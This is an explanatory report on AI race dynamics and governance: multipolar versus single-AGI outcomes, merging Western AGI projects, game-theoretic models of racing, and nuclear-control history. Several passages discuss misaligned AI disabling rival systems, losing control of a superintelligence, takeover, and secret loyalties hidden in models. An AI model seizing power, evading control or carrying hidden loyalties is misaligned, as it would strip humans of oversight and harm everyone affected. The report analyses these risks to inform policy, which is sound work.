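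### Can defenders keep up?

Ten systems offer little protection if the first one disables the rest. The chance of alignment would then go back to 10%, however many systems developers went on to build. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this possibility using three lengths of time. A is how long the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, D is how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and L is how far the second lags behind. The leader wins if

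A < L + D.

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind and needs three days to prepare its defence, so it will be ready on day 18. An attack that takes 30 days to prepare will fail, but one that takes ten days will succeed. The simplest version of the model treats a completed defence as perfect, so it does not matter how much more capable the leader is. It also assumes that every AI takes the same time to become able to attack or defend, so the length of that time does not affect the result.

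In the model, a single winner looks likely if attacks are quick. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attacker expects a lag of months but needs only days to attack, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. They also give provisional reasons to think defence may take longer than attack. If they are right, the outcome they consider safer, a world with several powers, is also the one governments would have to work harder to bring about.

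Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their argument partly on cybersecurity. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find just one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed. If both sides invest much more, the defender may find and repair almost all the flaws, and the advantage can shift to defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend developing systems that find and repair flaws automatically. These systems would also help people defend themselves against a misaligned AI, so they would be useful in both a unipolar and a multipolar world.

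Having more AI systems discourages attack, because an attacker must defeat all of them. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself. But each extra AGI project makes it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AI, or to detect and disable such systems in time, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that governments should encourage more projects. They are more confident about policies that make failed attacks harmful to the attacker and keep each AI uncertain about its rivals' abilities.

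The model leaves out bargaining because the weaker AI could not trust the stronger one to keep a promise. If trade were valuable enough to make the stronger AI keep its promises, several systems would be more likely to survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also admit that a long war between AI systems could kill people even if many of the systems were aligned. If such wars are likely enough, humanity might do better to run the risk once, with a single AI. They still tentatively prefer having several systems.

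### One Western project or several

The US government could face a narrower version of this choice in deciding whether to merge Western companies' AGI work into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which its authors call a rough research note, examines how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams within the project might still compete. The benefit might be modest, because regulation could also restrain racing if the companies stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

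The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could increase the American lead, which would give the United States more time to slow down or pause at the most dangerous stage. But a single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might merge its own projects in response or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically difficult if the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

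Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any separate company, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, so the rest of the world would have worse access. It would also work more closely with the US government, which has only one president. All this would increase the risk of a coup. Leaders could keep the most advanced systems for themselves, or give them secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group.

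Good design could reduce these risks. For example, the project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But separate companies have to compete to survive, while a single project would share its technology only because a policy required it, and a government can reverse a policy. Several governments could build checks into a joint project, but they could also remove those checks later.

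Merging companies' AI projects into one could improve or worsen information security. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and better access to government expertise. It would also be a more attractive target, and rivals might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. If it became very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought thinks that a merger would be more likely to keep the model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

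Overall, Forethought thinks nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It expects China to respond by speeding up, and it thinks the US government could regulate and protect several companies well enough.

The paper lists several ways its conclusion could be wrong. Only a single project might be secure enough, regulation might fail to stop companies racing, or China might lack the computing power to speed up. The conclusion also depends on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which the paper puts below 10%, an estimate it says is lower than many people's. Someone who thought the chance was 50% would care more about the ability to pause and might accept more concentrated power to get it.

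The note also covers only Western projects. Even if they all merged, China could still have its own, so the world could remain multipolar. A single world authority would have no rival country to provoke, which removes one of Forethought's objections. But there would also be no other country to resist an abuse of power, which strengthens Forethought's main objection.

Forethought disputes that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs could leave fewer projects but still more than one, and a government can work closely with companies through contracts. Forethought also suggests ways to stop the leading company from gaining a decisive advantage. Regulators could inspect how the company trains and uses its AI, and require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its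 best one. Selling weights would limit the company's lead, but more organisations would then hold powerful ones.

Forethought thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, so it advises governments to improve whichever one they get. Governments could limit a single project to safety testing and the first stage of training, and require it to share models close to the frontier with several companies that would adapt and sell them. If there are separate companies instead, governments could require them to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable AI. Research on information security and on preventing secret loyalties in AI systems would help in both cases, and governments could fund it before deciding whether to merge projects.

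## Does racing to be first make a country safer?

Supporters of racing usually believe that somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever their own government does. They want their own country to build it first, because they think only the leader can decide how carefully to proceed. Critics reply that a race would create much of the danger its supporters hope to avoid.

### The case for a lead

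Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A country eight months ahead could spend three of them on extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion and still lead by five, while a country level with its rival would have no time to spare. Aschenbrenner thought Washington could then use its strong position to oversee the creation of an international safety regime. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent if an authoritarian government got it first.

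The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its Manhattan Project recommendation later that year, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In September 2026, however, Amodei called for a slower pace.

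*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses two more arguments for speed. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay would postpone these benefits. The second is that slowing AI down may also slow down alignment research. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because what they learn from weak ones may not apply to strong ones, and they hope to use AI systems as alignment researchers.

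Racing can look sensible even to a government that takes the risk of extinction seriously. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that opposes racing, gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, or if going ahead raised the risk of another disaster, such as war, by more than ten percentage points.

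### What the argument assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind most arguments for racing:

- Somebody can build AGI, or AI of similar power, soon.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

Aschenbrenner's version needs several more:

- The leader can keep its lead despite spies, and no rival will attack before it finishes.
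- The leader's government will actually spend the lead on safety.
- The time it buys will be enough to solve the alignment problem.
- The people who control the winning system will not turn it against their own country.

The second assumption is already doubtful, since America's current lead of several months would be decisive only if AI progress became much faster. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the government would spend its lead on safety. They think the Trump administration, which says it wants "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan ends with China either accepting an American safety regime under pressure or having its government overthrown by force. They doubt that the United States could manage either without unacceptable losses.

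### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

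A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number m measures how much skill matters. When m is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n.

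If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the team gains d × s × e/m on average. Its AI also becomes more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, so the average cost is d/n. The teams stop changing their precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = m / (n × e),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

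With m = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams' enmity halves to 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

That last result depends on how little the teams know. In a second version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and the weakest teams take the greatest risks. In a third, all teams know one another's capabilities as well as their own. The table below gives the chance of disaster in all three versions, calculated from the paper's formulas with m = 1.

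| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Several organisations now publish rankings of the leading AI models, so the first column is probably the least realistic today. Reducing enmity still helps in the other two columns, but much less.

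The third version also bears on Aschenbrenner's argument. The most capable team always wins, and it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to drop its own and overtake. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead faces a 70% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.8 ahead faces a 20% chance. Within the model, Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a lead can allow a team to be safer. But enmity matters as much as the lead, so a policy that doubled both America's lead and the enmity between the two sides would not change the risk.

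More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Armstrong and colleagues still expect mergers to help in most cases. They also recommend building trust between teams and favouring kinds of AI research in which skimping on safety adds little speed.

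The model leaves out most of international politics. Teams cannot spy on one another, attack one another, sign an agreement or drop out. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and a team cannot learn how to make AI safer without slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's success. Some governments might feel that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than nuclear war. The model is therefore useful for showing which changes would make a race more or less dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

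### Would either side stop if the other did?

Many supporters of racing think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, applied this idea to AGI.

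Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table below shows the four stages. Each number is the payoff to one side.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
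| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that this is no longer true in the third row, but a cautious government would still race. If its rival held back, racing and not racing would both be worth 3, and if its rival raced, racing would be worth 1 instead of 0. A government has a reason to hold back only in the last row. Their case therefore depends heavily on the value of cooperation, which is one of the things racers doubt most.

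The last row of the table is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman think this describes the real situation, and they illustrate it with payoffs of 10 if neither side races, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With the payoffs in the table, p would have to be more than a third. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

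*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also found that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions in which the players cooperate to stop AGI from spreading.

Hunter Ash, quoted in the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defends racing by arguing that the winner takes everything and the loser cannot build its own AI in retaliation. He also thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. If he is right, being the only one to hold back is much worse than the payoffs above suggest. Lowering that payoff from 0 to −20 in Katzke and Futerman's example means a government would have to be 72% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

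But if AI is that powerful, a race between two countries might be just as disastrous as losing to a rival. If the payoff when both race is also −20, holding back is better as long as there is any chance that the rival will do the same. The disagreement therefore depends on whether losing would be much worse than a close race. People who fear Chinese domination more than war or a loss of control will tend to think it would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic because each side's actions affect the other's.

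Critics of racing also disagree with some arms-control specialists about whether an agreement is practical. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often look the same, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be easier to identify, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. Rendall and colleagues concede that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. An agreement might therefore give governments more time without solving the problem permanently.

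### The danger of war

Those who favour racing assume that superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other country. Katzke and Futerman argue that this assumption makes a race much more dangerous, because China and Russia would then have to treat an American project as a threat to their survival. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against its data centres and chip factories before the project finished, and hope that fear of nuclear war would limit the American response.

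Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such an attack, and they find a problem with each:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race against them.
- The project might stay secret. But its data centres, energy use and supply chain would be hard to hide.
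- Rivals might expect to win the race themselves. But then they would have to be close behind, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

If Chinese spies could steal the model weights, the American lead would not last. Better security would prevent this but give China more reason to attack. Theft is probably more likely than an attack at first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a powerful state's most determined efforts. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and nobody expected them to reach level four or five within a few months.

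An attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion, and the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

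In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act out a race to build very powerful AI, countries that fall behind regularly end up in direct military conflict, according to Katzke and Futerman. They quote a 2024 analysis in which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the country behind will probably feel justified in attacking, because no treaty protects its independence once the leader deploys its AI. Players lose nothing real when they start a war, and a game's rules affect which moves look attractive, so this is weak evidence about how often real governments would fight. The game's results do suggest that a leader could reduce the danger by giving its rivals credible guarantees before it wins.

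A race could also lead to a war that nobody planned. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival's hackers had already damaged its systems.

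The political scientist Sarah Kreps is less worried about speed because she thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do. In her chapter of a collection with colleagues, she argues that a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period and reduce the uncertainty. In another chapter, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies are already cutting corners on safety and security to keep up with one another.

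Kreps's remedy is openness, which might prevent a war by showing each side what the other can do. If the model by Armstrong and colleagues is right, the same information might lead developers in a close race to take fewer precautions. Competition may also make openness less likely, since a government that thinks its survival depends on winning has a strong reason to hide its progress.

### Winning the race and losing control

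A country that avoided war and finished first would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the assumptions motivating a race make it more likely and more serious. An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too. The leader would probably need extremely fast progress to gain such an advantage over rivals who were also improving their AI. Safety methods that worked on one system might then fail on a much more capable one a few weeks later.

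Aschenbrenner answers that the leader could slow down at that point. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race weakens its government's ability to stop. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI is no more capable than its developers know how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when a system is getting too close to this limit. These warnings are of little use if the developer cannot act on them because its rival is a month behind.

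They also argue that a race leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If new models would normally arrive every six months and a race cuts this to three, researchers have half as long to study each one before a more powerful model replaces it. This weakens the argument that alignment research needs rapid progress in AI, because researchers may need access to powerful systems but also need time to study each one.

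Supporters of racing could reply that AI systems will do most of the research and can do years of work in three months. That might be true, but developers would have to assign the systems to safety, and competition would tempt them to use the systems to build the next model instead. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible for that work in 2024, and the press reported that it had never kept the promise. That is only one company, and a government might behave differently. Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, or how large a lead would therefore be enough.

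Alignment would also solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and only the first is a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse of aligned AI by people who want to dominate, war to stop a rival, a series of shocks that cause society to collapse, and gradual disempowerment. Dealing with those four would require new laws, institutions and agreements, which take time. Democracies would find this especially difficult during a race, because they need public debate and racing encourages secrecy.

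Those racing to be first often say that they want to protect democracy, but the few people who controlled the winning system could use it to seize power at home. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the American constitution. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But they doubt that checks and balances could survive such a concentration of power, particularly if a small group had developed the system quickly and in secret.

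The critics are not entirely independent of one another. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall, and both of their papers cite *The Manhattan Trap*. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. Like Aschenbrenner, the critics offer mostly argument, because nobody has yet run a race to superintelligence.

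### Is China racing?

The case for racing is much weaker if no other country is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the rhetoric on both sides, concluded that the story of China racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public statements or in the available evidence about its investment and use of resources.

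Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar view in 2025. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight. A government that believed its survival depended on having the best AI would be very unlikely to let companies release their best models openly. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They point out that even the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

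The political scientist Graham Allison disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh. He expects AI to be at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a contest between a rising power and an established one, and thinks the United States can compete and win. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some people in the United States had noticed. Such talk is weak evidence of a race, but it counts against the idea that only Americans are preoccupied with superintelligence.

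The evidence about China is also limited because it is mostly public, and a government that had secretly decided to race would try to hide that decision. Open-weight models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that is behind can give its models away to win users and stop if it takes the lead.

Some of the people who promote the idea of a race have a financial interest in it. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat. OpenAI, for example, has opposed certain rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Such claims may be true, but a company's financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

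Much of the dispute is about what counts as racing. The Chinese government could want strong AI companies, better weapons and less dependence on American chips without making it a priority to build superintelligence first. Chinese companies could still build it first if American ones stopped for long enough, since Chinese models are only months behind. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States probably has more time than advocates of racing claim, and a Chinese race is not inevitable, but that would not show that the United States could safely stop on its own for a year or two.

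If the United States races to be first in AI, it could help push China into racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that Chinese leaders who saw the United States racing might conclude that they had to race to avoid domination, or that an agreement was no longer possible. American officials who had expected China to race might then think it would have done so anyway. Signs that China had started to race would include large government spending on a single project, an end to open-weight releases, and restrictions on where leading researchers could work. A government that watched for these signs could adjust its policy to what China was doing.

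### Preparing without racing

A government that is unsure about China's plans can still protect itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid a strategic disaster however AGI arrived. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. These measures would be useful whether or not China was racing, but they would offer less protection against a loss of control over AI, because a country well defended against other countries could still fall victim to its own AI or to someone else's.

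Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, even with rivals, to reduce the danger that a country loses control of a superintelligence. No country benefits if another loses control, so every government has a reason to pass on what it learns about alignment. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Some alignment research would be harder to share, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon. Governments would have to decide which results were safe to publish, but they could start sharing without a treaty.

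## Has a powerful technology ever been placed under one international body?

No international body has controlled a decisive military technology. Governments came closest in 1946, when the United States proposed international ownership of the most dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused. Governments later created an agency to inspect civilian nuclear programmes, a shared laboratory for particle physics and a shared satellite network, Intelsat. Only Intelsat came near to a world monopoly on its technology, and its satellites mostly carried telephone calls and television.

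The idea is older than the atomic bomb. In 1944, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the American Society of International Law discussed in detail an international air force that a world council could have used immediately against any aggressor. Enthusiasm had waned by the Dumbarton Oaks Conference a few months later, where the Allies planned the United Nations.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it formally offered to give up its monopoly in that period. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about AI. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US government needed a proposal to put to it. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had chaired a public power authority, asked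 a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to write one.

The experts thought inspection alone would not be enough. A country that could mine and refine uranium for its power stations would always be close to a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what it intended. They therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium mines and refineries, and every plant that could make material for weapons. Any national plant of this kind would then break the rules simply by existing. Countries could still run power stations under licence, with fuel from the authority.

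The authority would spread its own reactors and factories across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed and each host seized the plants on its territory, no country would end up with all of them. The experts did not say which countries would get which plants. Spreading out facilities in this way is one answer to the danger that the host of a joint AI project might take it over.

Their plan relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, which they hoped would make the fuel useless for bombs but leave it fit for power stations. This method does not work. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the plan became public.

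President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the experts and made their plan tougher and friendlier to business. He left most mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including nuclear attack, and wanted to bar Security Council members from vetoing that punishment. His plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

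Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order of the American one. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

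Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, the progress of its atomic research and the size of its uranium supply. Baruch was asking it to reveal both immediately, after which the United States could have abandoned the agreement and kept its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could be confident that the Soviet Union had no secret programme.

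Inspection was also a problem, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure the United States would have learned where to aim an attack on the Soviet programme. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions into the country at all. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

The veto mattered less, although it took up much of the debate. As Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out, a country that broke the treaty could veto punishment by the United Nations, but the other members could still go to war. Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

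Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take the risks. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and many American officials thought the United States would stay ahead for a long time. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think it might have succeeded only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating. They also warn that this is a single case and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

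American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1944 two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but one later war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

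The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot suggested threatening to bomb Soviet nuclear facilities if Moscow did not accept the Baruch Plan. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army could also have occupied much of Europe in response.

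### How the United States shut out its closest ally

Britain and the United States ran a joint nuclear project during the Second World War. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* explains that Britain was the first country to decide to build a bomb, in 1941. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead. A year later the American programme had overtaken theirs. Britain did not have the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join.

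The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 settled the dispute for the rest of the war. The United States and Britain pooled their efforts, and each promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee supervised the arrangement. The terms already favoured the United States. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, the partners would exchange scientific research freely but decide case by case what to share about building large plants. The American president would also decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

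Nobody checked compliance, so the partnership depended on promises, which turned out to be weak. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries chose to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

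The attempt to bring nuclear energy under a world body gave the United States a reason to share less with Britain, its closest partner. American officials feared that a new agreement with Britain would harm the UN talks on international control, because they might have to register it with the United Nations and make it public. They also worried that reactors in Britain would be exposed in a future war.

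Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Early drafts would have let scientists exchange some information with other countries, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for secrecy. The final version allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, even data about civilian uses. American officials treated the act as overriding the wartime agreements.

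Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain still had some bargaining power, because it was receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo and the American programme was short of ore. In January 1948 it agreed to let the United States have most of the uranium and to cancel the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto over the use of the bomb, in return for information in nine limited areas.

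Once the United States had its uranium, it had less reason to offer Britain further cooperation. In 1950 Britain discovered that Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in its nuclear programme, had spied for the Soviet Union, and the prospect of a joint programme disappeared. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The United States restored close cooperation only in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik made it feel vulnerable.

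A government thinking of joining an American-led AI project could conclude that it needs a commitment from Congress as well as the president, and that it should be careful about giving up whatever the United States needs from it. A country that supplies chip-making machines would keep its bargaining power, but one that mainly contributes knowledge cannot take that knowledge back.

### Inspection without ownership

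After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. States kept their own mines, reactors and laboratories. The agency inspected these and helped states use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made these checks compulsory for most countries. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament.

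States joined the treaty for different reasons. Many wanted nuclear technology or assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, and some already had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports how Boudreaux and colleagues explain why the treaty succeeded when the Baruch Plan had failed. They argue that by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, so neither expected to gain a lasting advantage, and both benefited from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

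IAEA inspectors work rather like auditors. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They try to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A board of 35 governments can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can still veto a response, a power Baruch wanted to remove.

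Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its account of what it had made. It is hard to say how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because cost and alliances also discouraged countries from building them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

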